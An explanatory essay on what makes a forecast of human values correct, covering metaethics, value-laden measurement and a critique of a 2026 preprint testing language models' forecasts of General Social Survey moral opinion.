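# What counts as a correct forecast of values, and whether the ground truth is itself value-laden

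## What a value forecast predicts and what could make it correct

A value forecast is a prediction of what a person or group will value, or would value under stated conditions. Pollsters make value forecasts when they project moral opinion ten years ahead. Relatives make them when they guess what an unconscious patient would have wanted. Some philosophers attempt a more ambitious forecast, of what people would care about if they knew everything relevant and had thought it through. The work is spread across survey research, medicine, moral philosophy and, recently, computer science, where researchers test how well language models predict people's survey answers.

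Checking a value forecast requires comparing it with the right answers, called the ground truth. The ground truth for a rain forecast is a gauge reading, which is the same whether or not the person taking it likes rain. For a value forecast, someone must first decide what counts as a right answer, and that decision may depend on their own values. Ground truth is value-laden when it depends on a judgement about what is good, right or important, rather than on observation alone.

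### One question, four targets

In an invented country, one adult in five now says that eating meat is wrong. A forecaster predicts that by 2046 most adults there will think it is wrong. The target of this forecast, or what it is about, could be any of the following (all figures are invented).

- Later reported opinion. In 2046 a polling firm puts the question to a representative sample and counts the answers. If 43 per cent answer "wrong", the forecast has failed.
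- Opinion after organised reflection. In the same year a university brings a few hundred randomly chosen adults together for a weekend, gives them briefing papers on farming and animal behaviour, lets them question experts and argue with each other, and polls them at the end. If 58 per cent now answer "wrong", the forecast has come true.
- Idealised values, which are what people would value with full information and careful reflection. Nobody can run this test. A weekend is a long way from full information, and the figure at the end of an ideal process might be 90 per cent or 30. Philosophers also dispute whether there is one figure to find.
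- Moral truth, which is whether eating meat is in fact wrong. It could be wrong while 43 per cent think so, and it could be permissible while 58 per cent condemn it.

People sometimes use predictions of future opinion as evidence of moral truth. The philosopher John Danaher, in *Axiological Futurism* (2021), mentions American judges who decided constitutional cases partly out of a desire to be on the "right side of history". A judge who reasons this way predicts what later generations will think and treats that prediction as evidence of who is right.

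A near-perfect score on one target does not guarantee a good score on another. A forecaster who predicted exactly 43 per cent would have no error on later reported opinion but would miss opinion after organised reflection by 15 percentage points. Neither result is the "real" score. A supermarket chain planning its meat counters has good reason to care about the poll, while someone deciding what to eat for dinner may not care about it.

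A pollster can count moral opinions without making value judgements, even though the opinions themselves express values. Counting the people who ticked "wrong" takes no more moral judgement than counting the people who ticked "left-handed". She may well make value judgements elsewhere, for instance when she decides whether to include sixteen-year-olds in the sample, or whether to group "wrong in most cases" with "always wrong". But critics can identify those decisions and test how much each one affects the result, and some will barely change it.

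A forecast of moral opinion can be true without showing what people ought to do. For a very long time, most societies treated slaves as morally inferior to free men. A forecaster in such a society who predicted that the majority would go on thinking so for another decade would have been right, but that would not have made slavery any more acceptable.

### From "is" to "ought"

The general point behind the slavery example comes from David Hume, in his *Treatise of Human Nature* of 1739–40. In Philosophy Now's *Hume on Is and Ought* it appears as a slogan, No-Ought-From-Is: nobody can deduce a moral conclusion, one with a word like "ought" in it, from premises that contain no moral words. Applied to the invented country, the faulty argument runs:

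1. In 2046 most adults will judge that eating meat is wrong.
2. Therefore eating meat is wrong.

The argument is valid only with an added premise, such as "whatever most adults in 2046 judge to be wrong is wrong". That premise is itself a moral claim, and an unattractive one. A more modest premise is that people in 2046 will have thought about the matter for longer and so are more likely to be right. Many people would accept this, but it still relies on a view about what makes moral judgement reliable, which a poll can't establish.

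Pekka Väyrynen notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Thick Ethical Concepts* that the gap between "is" and "ought" can exist even if values are a special kind of fact. Someone who believes in objective moral facts can therefore accept Hume's point. For them, the wrongness of eating meat would be a fact, but not one that follows from a survey. Values might also be supported by evidence they can't be deduced from. Anna Alexandrova's *Can the science of well-being be objective?* (2018) quotes Elizabeth Anderson's remark that evidence supports scientific theories even though no valid deduction leads from one to the other. By analogy, later opinion might be evidence about what is right without entailing it. Philosophers who hold the stronger doctrine that Väyrynen calls the autonomy of ethics would reject even this. They think no reasonable inference of any kind leads from purely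 non-evaluative premises to an evaluative conclusion, so the forecaster needs the extra evaluative premise from the start.

### Words that describe and judge at once

The gap looks clear when the moral word is "wrong", but less clear with words like "coward", "lie", "brutality" and "gratitude". Bernard Williams gave these as examples of thick ethical concepts in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), and described the use of such concepts as both world-guided and action-guiding. Facts settle whether a man is a coward, at least in clear cases, and calling him one also gives people a reason to treat him in certain ways. "Good", "right" and "ought" are thin by comparison, because someone who calls an act good conveys hardly anything about what happened.

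For a forecaster, the difference affects what the evaluator (whoever chooses the questions, codes the answers or sets the scoring rule) has to do. A poll can settle "By 2046 most people will call factory farming cruel" because it is a forecast about opinion. The evaluator has to apply the word "cruel" herself to score "By 2046 farming will be less cruel," which is a forecast about farms.

Hilary Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, argues that we can't remove the judgement from "cruel" by defining it as "causing deep suffering". Surgeons before anaesthesia caused terrible pain but were not normally cruel. A person who debauches a young woman to keep her from fulfilling a great talent may be extremely cruel even if she never feels any obvious pain. Putnam thinks that sorting such cases requires being able to take up, at least in imagination, the evaluative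 point of view from which the word makes sense. Defenders of a sharp line between fact and value have answered that "cruel" splits into a descriptive part and an attitude, or that it was a purely factual word all along. The dispute is unresolved, but a forecaster can partly avoid it by making clear to everyone beforehand that the forecast is about a checklist for deep suffering. Inspectors can then score the forecast, whether or not the checklist captures cruelty.

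Philippa Foot used thick concepts to attack the is/ought gap. She argued that anyone who accepts that an act causes offence by indicating lack of respect must accept that it is rude, and that to call it rude is to condemn it. A condemnation would then follow from a description. The usual reply uses a word whose values many people reject, such as "lewd". Someone can agree that an act is an overt sexual display, and so lewd by the ordinary criteria, while seeing nothing bad in it. Väyrynen thinks it unclear whether this reply succeeds, since a dried plum is still a prune even if someone refuses to call it one. Even if Foot is right, her argument would do little for the judge who wants to be on the right side of history, because he infers what is wrong from what people will believe, and "wrong" is a thin word with no such description attached to it.

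Williams also argued that an outside observer can learn to anticipate how a community will use its thick concepts without sharing its values, although he has to grasp imaginatively what each concept is for. He can call the locals' judgements true while declining to make them himself. Williams compared this to a school where only pupils may use the slang name "Weeds" for a building. An outsider can't properly use the name himself, but he can confirm that what a pupil said about Weeds was true. In the same way, an evaluator who thinks chastity a silly ideal can score forecasts about whom a strict community will call chaste.

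Forecasts about reflection are harder because, as Williams says in the same pages, people who ask whether their concepts are good ones to live by often drop or replace them. He concluded that, on one way of understanding ethical practice, "reflection can destroy knowledge". A forecaster might predict whom the strict community would call chaste after long reflection, but the community may have stopped using the word by then.

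### Mixed claims, and what a fixed definition buys

Science also uses concepts of this kind, and they affect the numerical results. Alexandrova calls a hypothesis mixed if it is an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation and the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential (concerned with what is good for a person), political or aesthetic value judgement about the nature of that variable. One of her examples is the claim that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. Commuting time can be measured in minutes, but well-being requires some view of what it is for a life to go well. Psychologists work with three such views: a favourable balance of positive over negative emotions, satisfaction with one's life as a whole, and flourishing, which includes competence, relationships and a sense of meaning.

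Whether a forecast of well-being is correct can depend on whether well-being means life satisfaction or emotional balance. Alexandrova cites a 2010 article by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton titled "High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being." If that finding holds, someone who forecast that higher incomes would raise well-being was right about life satisfaction but wrong about emotional balance. The choice of definition also limits what a researcher can discover. If she uses a life-satisfaction questionnaire, she will never find a constant complainer whose life is going well, and if she uses a purely emotional measure, she will never find a tortured artist whose life is going well, even if the artist warmly endorses that life.

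By Alexandrova's definition, a forecast that 43 per cent will answer "wrong" is hardly mixed, because counting answers presupposes no view of what wrongness is. A forecast of opinion after organised reflection is more mixed than it looks, because somebody has to choose the briefing papers and decide which experts are respectable enough to invite. A forecast of idealised values is thoroughly mixed, since "full information" and "careful reflection" are standards for thinking well. A bare claim about moral truth falls outside the category because it isn't an empirical hypothesis.

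Ernest Nagel argued in *The Structure of Science* (1961) that a value-laden definition doesn't have to spoil a measurement. He separated appraising, in which a scientist endorses an ideal and judges things by it, from estimating, in which she only reports how far something has the features that the ideal specifies. A scientist can turn a mixed claim into an estimate by making it conditional, as in "if well-being is life satisfaction, then long commutes are associated with lower well-being." Uwe Peters defends this approach in *Values in science* (2020). If scientists define their concepts at the outset and keep those definitions explicit, their conclusions are correct or incorrect relative to the definitions, whether or not anyone shares the values behind them.

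Alexandrova replies that the "if" only moves the value judgement to another place, because somebody still has to pick the definition. She goes through the ways of avoiding the choice:

- Scientists could borrow the definition of the community they study. But people within one community disagree about well-being, and any rule for settling the disagreement is itself normative. Peters answers that scientists could use the majority's notion and report how many people reject it.
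- They could test every theory of well-being. There are too many, she objects, once the list includes knowledge of God and meditative states. Peters answers that a scientist might pick a theory simply because nobody has tested it yet.
- They could leave the choice to philosophers or to elected officials. Alexandrova's main objection comes here. Value judgements recur all the way through a study, and scientists learn things about value from their facts. Because divorce scholars know the consequences of divorce, she says, they conceive of it as an opportunity for personal growth and not merely a loss, and on that view it is worth studying how divorced people cope long afterwards as well as their immediate shock and loneliness. Peters answers that philosophers and officials who did their job properly would listen to them.

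On scoring alone, Peters seems to have the stronger argument, and Alexandrova concedes much of it. She allows that once all the value decisions are in place, values need play no further part in whether scientists accept the hypothesis. Two people who disagree about meat can agree that a forecast of 50 per cent missed an observed 43 per cent by seven points. But she is right that one line at the top of a study seldom contains all the value decisions. The university in the invented country, for example, will have to decide what to do about the discussion table where one cattle farmer shouted everybody else down. If the organisers decide after they have seen the results, their values can influence the score. This is the reason to have a resolution procedure, a set of steps fixed in advance for declaring a forecast right or wrong, and to write it in more detail than seems necessary.

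A fixed definition can still be a bad one. Alexandrova warns of inattention, where scientists fail to notice that they have made a value judgement, and imposition, where they build in a view of well-being that the people under study have good reason to reject. She recommends stating the value judgements openly, checking whether the result holds under rival conceptions of well-being, and, if it doesn't, putting the choice to the people it affects. Britain's Office for National Statistics did something like this between 2010 and 2012, when it published draft measures of national well-being and asked the public what was missing. Peters thinks that Nagel's "if" already helps against both dangers. It clearly helps against inattention, but it helps less against imposition, because a government that adopts a measure as its official target is likely to drop the "if".

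### What each metaethical position would count as correct

A forecaster might claim that eating meat will turn out to have been wrong. How such a claim about moral truth could be correct depends on metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims are and what, if anything, makes them true.

| Position | What its defenders hold | When the forecast would be correct |
|---|---|---|
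| Realism | Some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks of them. | If eating meat is wrong, even if nobody ever comes to agree. |
| Relativism | Moral claims are true or false only relative to the standards of a culture or other group. | If the standards of the group in question condemn eating meat. The forecaster has to name the group and the date. |
| Subjectivism | A moral claim reports the attitudes of the person who makes it. | For each speaker who disapproves of eating meat, and for nobody else. |
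| Constructivism | Moral truths are whatever a suitable procedure of reasoning or agreement would yield. | If people who followed that procedure would condemn eating meat. |
| Expressivism | People use moral sentences mainly to express attitudes such as disapproval, and not to describe facts. | No fact could verify it in the realist's sense. Someone who calls it correct is voicing the same disapproval. |
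| Error theory | People who make moral claims are trying to describe moral facts, and there are no such facts. | Never. |

Every row below the first describes a form of moral anti-realism, which denies that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks, though some philosophers classify certain constructivist theories as realist. The table also leaves out differences between versions of expressivism. Many expressivists call moral claims true, and think "it is true that eating meat is wrong" adds nothing to "eating meat is wrong".

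All six camps agree on what the 2046 poll found. Even an error theorist, who thinks the 43 per cent believe something false, accepts that the figure is 43 per cent. The camps disagree about whether the 43 per cent are right, and that disagreement affects how many separate targets a forecast can have. A constructivist may treat idealised values and moral truth as a single target, provided that the idealisation matches the procedure she favours. For a subjectivist, an honest poll provides nearly all the ground truth anyone could want. A relativist would rely on the poll a little less, because a group's standards may differ from what most of its members think this year. Only a realist can hold that we might know everyone's reflective opinion perfectly and still not know whether the 43 per cent are right.

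### Axiological futurism

Danaher proposes a way to study future values that he calls axiological futurism (axiology is the theory of what is good and bad). He defines it as explicit and systematic inquiry into the "axiological possibility space" of future human and post-human civilisations, and into how a civilisation might move within that space. Each point in the space is a complete set of values, specifying which things are good or bad, which beings deserve moral concern, how the goods and the beings rank against each other, and what attitude to take towards them (for example, whether to maximise a good or protect it).

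Danaher thinks the ways a society's values can change are fairly simple. The society can add a good to its list or remove one, widen or narrow the circle of beings that count morally, or re-rank the goods it already recognises. A swing against eating meat would most naturally be a widening of the circle. The causes are more complicated. Danaher divides them into intellectual drivers, such as arguments and newly discovered inconsistencies, and material drivers, above all technology, and he expects the two to reinforce each other. He draws on the historian Ian Morris, who traced the values of foraging, farming and fossil-fuel societies to how they captured energy. Danaher's own sketch replaces energy with intelligence. It places societies inside a triangle by how much they rely on the intelligence of individuals, groups or machines, and he expects each kind of reliance to favour its own values.

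Danaher claims rather little about correctness. He separates a descriptive inquiry, into how values will or might change, from a normative one, into how they should. He takes no position on whether timeless moral truths exist, and argues that values would be worth studying either way, because people's awareness of such truths and attitudes to them have changed over time. Some of those changes may have brought people closer to the truth and others may have taken them further away, but only the normative inquiry has to judge which. He aims to map possible trajectories and plan for them, which he calls scenario planning, and he disclaims precise prediction.

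The modesty is sensible, but it makes the map of possibilities hard to prove wrong. The map can be useful or useless, but it is unclear what observation in 2046 would contradict it. The triangle comes closer to a testable forecast because Danaher claims that promoting certain technologies will promote certain values, but he gives no dates or quantities for scoring that claim.

Danaher also raises a problem for any published value forecast. People who like the idea of a society without privacy can cite the prediction to argue for changing the law, and people who hate the idea can lobby to stop it. The forecast then helps to produce or prevent the opinion that an evaluator would later score it against. He answers that all study of the future has this problem, which is true, but the forecast is still hard to score.

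*Predicting what future people value*, an introduction to the field on the Effective Altruism Forum, drew two comments that bear on how much a correct forecast would be worth. One reader asked what progress anyone had made. The author pointed to work by Robin Hanson and Nick Bostrom on how evolutionary pressure might select against compassionate values, for example in a race to colonise space, but granted that nobody could yet call these successful predictions. Another reader suggested that predicting the values of wiser descendants might be to anti-realists what moral philosophy is to realists. The author replied that future values needn't be wiser, because evolution doesn't select for wisdom, and that people might want to foresee a bad drift so they can change it. If people heed such a warning, the forecaster's accuracy score will suffer, even though she hoped the forecast would prove false.

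## Forecasting Americans' moral opinions from the General Social Survey

*Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (Ghenis 2026) tests language models by asking them what percentage of Americans will give a certain answer to a moral question in a certain year, then comparing their predictions with the General Social Survey. Danaher's map of future values has no such dates or quantities. Max Ghenis works at PolicyEngine, which builds software for simulating how policies affect households. His study is a preprint that no journal has reviewed. He did not preregister his hypotheses and methods before seeing the results, and he describes all of his analyses as exploratory.

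NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, has run the General Social Survey (GSS) since 1972. More than 75,000 people had taken part by 2024. NORC avoids rewording old questions, so that a change in the percentages is more likely to come from a change in opinion.

Ghenis's interest in moral opinion comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values. The usual methods, such as training a model on people's ratings of its outputs or writing principles for it to follow, treat those values as fixed. Ghenis objects that opinion on slavery, women's suffrage and interracial marriage has changed enormously, so a system fitted to today's values may suit later people badly. He proposes treating alignment partly as a forecasting problem, in which researchers predict how values will change and use the predictions to help decide what AI systems should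 aim at. He stresses that anyone can test such predictions, while philosophical theories of ideal values are harder to test.

### Hiding the later years

Ghenis uses a temporal holdout test, in which the forecaster sees only the early part of a record. He picks a cut-off year, gives a language model the survey percentages up to that year, asks it for the percentage in a later year, and compares its answer with the actual figure. For one of the 2024 forecasts, he told OpenAI's GPT-4o that it was a social scientist in 2021, listed six past percentages, and asked for a single number between 0 and 100.

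A language model may have been trained on the later figures, so leaving them out of the prompt is not enough. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, and according to NORC's *America's Social Mirror*, fieldwork for the 2024 survey ran from April to December 2024, so the training data can't include the results. GPT-4o's age is an advantage here, because a model trained in 2026 could have had the results in its training data.

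Ghenis compares the models with simpler methods. The naive baseline repeats the last observed percentage. Other methods extend a straight line through the past figures, or project recent changes forward with standard time-series formulas (ARIMA and exponential smoothing). Predicting an unseen future year is harder than the tasks in most earlier work with this survey. In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, for example, Kim and Lee (2023) trained language models on GSS answers from 1972 to 2021 to fill in missing responses, estimate opinion in years when NORC had not asked a question, and predict answers to new questions.

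### Fourteen years ahead

In the longest test, an older OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, received figures up to 2010 and predicted those for 2024. Ghenis reports a mean absolute error (the average distance between the predicted and observed percentages) of 6.4 percentage points over 16 questions. Repeating the 2010 figures would have given an error of 9.2 points, 1.44 times as large. The model's prediction was closer than the 2010 figure on 14 of the 16 questions.

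This test is less clean than the GPT-4o one because the prompt stopped at 2010 but the model's training data ran to September 2021. That data could have included eleven more years of news about marijuana laws and abortion, as well as published survey results. Ghenis lists this as a limitation.

He also reports that the model got the direction of change right on 15 of the 16 questions, although his table shows only 14. One of the two misses is the share of people who call themselves liberal, which was 29 per cent in both years, so perhaps he did not count it as a miss. A high score was easy to get, because 13 of the 16 percentages moved in the liberal direction and a forecaster who predicted a liberal shift on every question would have got those 13 right.

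Two other numbers in the study do not match.

- The introduction says that language models beat linear extrapolation, ARIMA and exponential smoothing by a factor of 2.2, while the results and conclusion give 1.44. The larger figure seems to come from a different experiment, described in *Simulating Values*, a chapter of Ghenis's online book. There GPT-4o predicted 17 questions from 2021 to 2024 with an average miss of 4.8 points, against 7.2 for a straight line and 10.6 for the historical mean. Dividing 10.6 by 4.8 gives 2.2. The rival in that comparison is the average of all past years, which is bound to do badly on opinions that have climbed for decades. Against the straight line the advantage is 1.5.
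- The table of questions has the heading "16 total" and 17 rows. The extra row is the question on same-sex relations, which is missing from the table of fourteen-year results.

The chapter's table also omits the naive baseline of repeating the 2021 figure, which is hard to beat over three years. The preprint gives both the 2021 and 2024 figures for six of the questions, and on those the baseline would have missed by 3.3 points on average. GPT-4o missed by 4.8 points over all seventeen questions. The six may be easier than the other eleven, but the gap is a reason to doubt that GPT-4o beat the baseline.

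The models' intervals were also far too narrow. Their 90 per cent intervals contained the right answer about 40 to 50 per cent of the time, and the statistical baselines did no better. When Ghenis instead asked GPT-4o for a spread of possible values, its 80 per cent intervals contained the answer 59 per cent of the time. He then widened the intervals by 21 per cent. He chose that factor because it fitted the 2024 results best, so those results can't show whether the widened intervals are reliable. One of them, for support for legal marijuana in 2050, runs from 57 to 103 per cent, although support can't exceed 100 per cent.

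### The question that reversed

Since 1973 the GSS has asked, "What about sexual relations between two adults of the same sex?" Respondents can answer "always wrong", "almost always wrong", "wrong only sometimes" or "not wrong at all". Ghenis tracks the share who answer "not wrong at all", which was 11 per cent in 1973, 13 per cent in 1990, 42 per cent in 2010 and 62 per cent in 2021.

GPT-4o predicted 69 per cent for 2024, but the survey result was 54.7. The prediction was off by 14 points, while repeating the 2021 figure would have been off by 7. The prediction was also higher than the recent trend implied, since three more years at the pace of 2018 to 2021 would have brought the figure to 67.

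A careful forecaster in October 2023 would have had some warning, because NORC had released the 2022 figure, 61 per cent, in May 2023, and the polling company Gallup had recorded a sharp fall on a similar question that year. The prompt left out the 2022 figure and set the date at 2021, so the test doesn't show what GPT-4o would have predicted if Ghenis had asked it to use everything it knew.

For this question, extending the trend looks skilful when the forecast starts in 2010 but poor when it starts in 2021. Someone in 2010 who extended the previous decade's pace would have predicted about 60 per cent for 2024 and missed by roughly 6 points, while someone who repeated the 2010 figure would have missed by 13.

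*Simulating Values* gives the 2022 figure as 72 per cent, which would make the fall 17 points. The General Social Survey's page for the *homosex* item lists the raw number of people who gave each answer, and these counts support the preprint. In 2022, 1,377 of the 2,249 people who chose one of the four answers, or 61 per cent, said "not wrong at all".

### Which of the evaluator's choices move the score

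Ghenis codes every question by its "liberal" answer, such as opposing the death penalty or saying that the government spends too little on health. Some of the labels are odd. When the question is whether other people can be trusted, he codes "can trust" as the liberal answer, though many conservatives would not consider trusting others a liberal view.

Relabelling the answers can't change the size of a miss. If GPT-4o predicts that 69 per cent will say "not wrong at all", it has also predicted 31 per cent for the other answers, where the survey found 45.3. The miss is 14.3 points both times. With p for the predicted percentage and y for the observed one, |(100 − p) − (100 − y)| = |p − y|. (This holds for a forecast that already exists. If Ghenis had asked GPT-4o how many people would call same-sex relations wrong, it might not have said 31.)

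The choice of which answer to label liberal affects the bias, which is the average error with its sign kept. Ghenis reports a bias of −4.4 points for the fourteen-year test, so the model predicted fewer liberal answers than respondents gave. Swapping the labels on every question would change this to +4.4. The formula in his methods section would also give +4.4, because it subtracts the prediction from the observation, while his results subtract the observation from the prediction. Swapping the labels on a single question changes the size of the bias as well. If support for the death penalty counted as the liberal answer, the bias would be −3.2, and the mean absolute error would still be 6.4.

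The choice of questions affects both the model's error and its advantage over the naive baseline. Marijuana and health spending account for almost half of that total advantage, and without them the ratio falls from 1.44 to 1.28. Several questions are only loosely about morals, such as the one on education spending, where the model missed by one point. On marijuana, premarital sex, abortion and the death penalty, it missed by about 10 points on average, against 14 for the naive baseline. Deciding which questions count as moral can therefore add several points to the error. Ghenis also acknowledges that all his questions had shown some change in the past, which may make the models look better by comparison, because a naive baseline does best on opinions that don't change.

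The cut-off between answers does too. The raw counts allow a check on the same-sex question for 2018 and 2021. The last column shows how far off a forecast of no change would have been.

| Answers that count as acceptance | 2018 | 2021 | Miss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "not wrong at all" | 57% | 62% | 5.5 |
| Also "wrong only sometimes" | 63% | 69% | 6.2 |
| Everything except "always wrong" | 67% | 73% | 6.8 |

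The differences here are small, but choosing between the rows is a value judgment. Someone who thinks "wrong only sometimes" is still a condemnation will choose the top row, and someone interested in the decline of absolute prohibitions will choose the bottom one.

Middle answers raise a similar problem. On the question of whether the government should reduce inequality, Ghenis counts the top three points of a seven-point scale as liberal and the midpoint as not liberal. *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022), which forecasts answers to the same survey, drops neutral responses. If 40 people agree, 20 are neutral and 40 disagree, Ghenis's coding gives 40 per cent agreement and Strimling's gives 50. The 2022 paper also uses NORC's weights, which correct for groups that are over- or under-represented in the sample. Ghenis mentions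 no weights, and his figures for 2018, 2021 and 2022 match the raw counts.

Anyone who accepts Ghenis's codings can recompute the 6.4 from his published table. But he did not publicly commit to those codings before seeing the results, and he recommends preregistration for future work.

### Was the fall noise?

In his discussion section, Ghenis calls the fall from 62 to 55 per cent noise, but in his conclusion he says that nobody yet knows whether it is noise or a sustained reversal. The conclusion fits the evidence better. He suspects noise because the figure had long been rising, NORC changed how it conducts the survey, and the fieldwork took place in a polarised election year.

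He compares the seven-point fall with a much smaller dip in 1990, when the figure slipped from 14 to 13 per cent. In the raw counts, the largest drop between consecutive surveys before 2024 is about three points, from 1989 to 1990, when fewer than a thousand people a year chose one of the four answers. Chance alone is also unlikely to explain the 2024 fall. If about the same share of the sample answered the question in 2024 as in 2022, the sampling error on the difference between the two years is around three points either way (somewhat more with weighting), and the difference is about six.

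NORC interviewed people face to face for decades, then moved the 2021 survey to the web because of the pandemic. Strimling and his co-authors report that the response rate fell from 60 per cent in 2018 to 17 per cent in 2021. NORC (2024) notes that making the web the main mode can also shift the distribution of answers. Ghenis suggests that people are more candid online than with an interviewer because they feel less pressure to give the socially approved answer.

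But the timing doesn't fit this explanation. NORC's *What's New in 2024* says that the 2024 survey kept the 2022 design, with the same mix of web, face-to-face and telephone responses, and again randomly assigned people to be offered either the web survey or an interview first. Most of the fall, from 61 to 55 per cent, happened between those two surveys. Greater candour online doesn't explain the fall well either. If web respondents were readier to admit disapproval, acceptance should have looked low in 2021, when NORC relied on the web, but it peaked that year.

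NORC still asks researchers to warn readers that changes in 2021, 2022 and 2024, relative to historical trends, may come from the new methods. The warning applies to the rise in acceptance as well as the fall, because acceptance rose by more than five points between 2018 and 2021, when the survey mode changed and the response rate fell sharply. Survey method is therefore at least as good a reason to doubt that last part of the rise, which GPT-4o's forecast extended, as it is to doubt the fall.

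Ghenis's figures by party also hint that the sample matters. Between 2021 and 2024, acceptance fell by 5 points among Democrats, 2 among independents and 7 among Republicans. If each group's share of the sample had stayed the same, the overall fall would have been an average of those three, and so smaller than 7 points. The mix of respondents must therefore have changed too. The figures don't show whether Americans had moved between these groups or NORC had reached different people.

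Downey (2023) attributes most of the long rise to people changing their minds and younger generations replacing older ones. Generational replacement can't explain the three-year fall, because it happens too slowly and Ghenis finds falls of 7 to 10 points in every age group, including 10 points among people under 30. Either many people changed their minds or the survey reached a different set of people.

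Evidence from outside the GSS also counts against a temporary election effect. In Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), the share of Americans who call gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable falls from 71 per cent in 2022 to 64 per cent in 2023, a year before the election, and is 62 per cent in May 2026, eighteen months after it. Acceptance fell by 21 points from its 2022 level among Republicans and hardly changed among Democrats. Gallup asks a different question, so its percentages can't be compared directly with the GSS's, but they suggest that opinion itself changed and that the change has lasted at least three years, though it could still reverse. NORC's latest GSS is from 2024, so GSS data can't yet show whether the change is temporary.

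### Moving the target

Ghenis argues separately that the interesting question for alignment is what humanity would value after "extended reflection under post-scarcity conditions" (when nobody lacks material goods). That would make the answer Americans gave in one election year largely irrelevant. He recommends that researchers forecast values under stated conditions, such as abundance, good information, time to deliberate and no political manipulation, rather than for particular dates.

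This has some merit. He used survey answers as a stand-in for what he wanted to know, and he mentioned "post-reflection values" in his introduction, so he did not invent the new target to explain away a bad score. Someone designing a system to last for decades has good reason to care more about the long run than about 2024. People also answer surveys in a hurry, partly with their party's views in mind.

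Ghenis offers some evidence for what the conditional forecast would be. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that as societies become materially secure, their values shift from order and survival towards autonomy and tolerance. In the 2024 survey, 43 per cent of the poorest quarter of respondents (median income $7,700) said same-sex relations were not wrong at all, compared with 67 per cent of the richest quarter (median income $139,000). Ghenis reads the 24-point gap as "headroom", room for acceptance to grow as people get richer. He says in one passage that the gap isn't just correlation, but in his limitations he takes the safer view that it is correlation and that education and city life may explain it. Rich Americans in 2024 also live in a society where most people aren't rich, so their answers are weak evidence about a world without scarcity.

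The larger problem with the new target is that no result could count against it. GPT-4o's forecast for 2024 was wrong by 14 points, but a forecast about people who have reflected without scarcity can't be checked this way. Nobody will ever survey those people, and philosophers dispute whether reflection would lead them to any one answer. If acceptance had reached 69 per cent in 2024, Ghenis could have reported a success for the method. When it fell to 55, Ghenis treated the fall as a disturbance on the way to the views people would reach after reflection. Since a bad result can't count against the method, a good one wouldn't mean it had passed a test.

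The conditions also reintroduce the evaluator's values, and with more effect than the liberal labels had. To forecast opinion in "the absence of political manipulation", someone must decide which campaigns were manipulation. Ghenis treats the political mobilisation around the 2024 election as a disturbance, but gay rights organisations also mobilised people for decades, and he counts the resulting rise as the underlying trend. One could defend this distinction by arguing that one side had better arguments, but that would be a moral argument, which can't be derived from the survey. In *Simulating Values*, he calls it a "fair critique" that deciding what counts as reflection may smuggle in values, and answers that researchers should make their choices openly and that others could choose differently.

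Ghenis says in the preprint that even an accurate forecast that people would endorse something after reflection wouldn't justify building it into an AI system. He wants a ban on using forecasts to override people's explicit present preferences without a democratic mandate. This position is easier to defend than the book chapter's. The last step of the chapter's proposal is to use the projection as an alignment target, and the chapter ends by suggesting that such a forecast might be the most responsible target anyone can specify.

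Ghenis could keep both targets and score only the one he can observe. He has started by publishing dated forecasts, which he calls registered predictions, that put acceptance of same-sex relations at 66 per cent in 2030 and 80 per cent in 2100. The 80 per cent interval for 2030 runs from 57 to 75, and acceptance is already below that range. However, the chapter gives 62 per cent for 2030, with an interval from 49 to 75. A survey result of 55 per cent that year would fall within the chapter's interval but outside the registered one, so he should say now which forecast counts.

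### Experts, and a forecast with a theory behind it

Social scientists also struggle to beat simple forecasting rules. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues, 2023) describes two tournaments run by the Forecasting Collaborative. Social scientists received historical data on subjects such as political polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias, and submitted preregistered forecasts for each month of the coming year. In the first tournament, 86 teams made 359 forecasts. On average, these were no more accurate than historical means, straight lines, random walks (which assume no predictable direction) or the pooled guesses of 802 members of the public. The scientists who did better had expertise in the subject, worked across disciplines, used simpler models and relied on past data.

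The pattern in Ghenis's fourteen-year test also appears in newer work on language models. *ChronoCulture* (2026) compares six models' answers with survey responses across countries and years, and reports that when attitudes shift strongly, the models capture the direction of change better than its size. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) reports that models also show change in countries where the surveys recorded little.

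Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson started instead from a theory of why opinions change. They assume that arguments about harm, fairness and liberty can persuade almost anyone, while arguments about authority or purity persuade mainly conservatives. If people can defend an opinion more easily than its opposite with arguments about harm, fairness or liberty, that opinion should therefore become more common, and the larger this "argument advantage", the faster it should spread.

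To measure the advantage, the researchers show participants a moral question and a list of general arguments. Participants tick the arguments that justify their own answer and, separately, the ones they expect the other side to use. For each widely accepted argument, the researchers subtract the share of participants who chose it against the opinion from the share who chose it in favour, then average the differences. The score lies between −1 and 1. Men and women, young and old, and supporters and opponents of an opinion all produce nearly the same score. The evaluator doesn't have to label any answer liberal, but does rely on a prior theory about which arguments are widely acceptable.

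The forecast then adds a constant amount of drift per unit of time, on a scale that keeps the result between 0 and 100 per cent:

- If y is the share of people who hold an opinion, its logit is log(y / (1 − y)).
- The drift in the logit is α + β × (argument advantage). From past trends on 97 opinions the researchers estimated α at about 0 and β at about 0.24.
- Converting back gives a percentage. A total drift of 0.5 takes an opinion from 50 to 62 per cent, but from 90 to only 94.

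Before seeing the next survey, they published forecasts for 102 opinions and committed to a test that the forecasts would pass only if they came closer to the results than a prediction of no change. The pandemic delayed the survey to 2021, and it included 60 of the 102 questions. The table gives the average squared error, so lower is better.

| Forecast | All 60 questions | Without 14 questions tied to recent events |
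|---|---|---|
| No change | 32.7 | 21.3 |
| Past trend continues | 29.7 | 18.3 |
| Argument advantage | 29.7 | 15.7 |

The model narrowly passed its test. Its squared error of 29.7 corresponds to a typical error of about 5.4 points, compared with 5.7 for predicting no change. On all 60 questions, the theory did no better than extending the trend. It predicted the direction of change correctly 68 per cent of the time.

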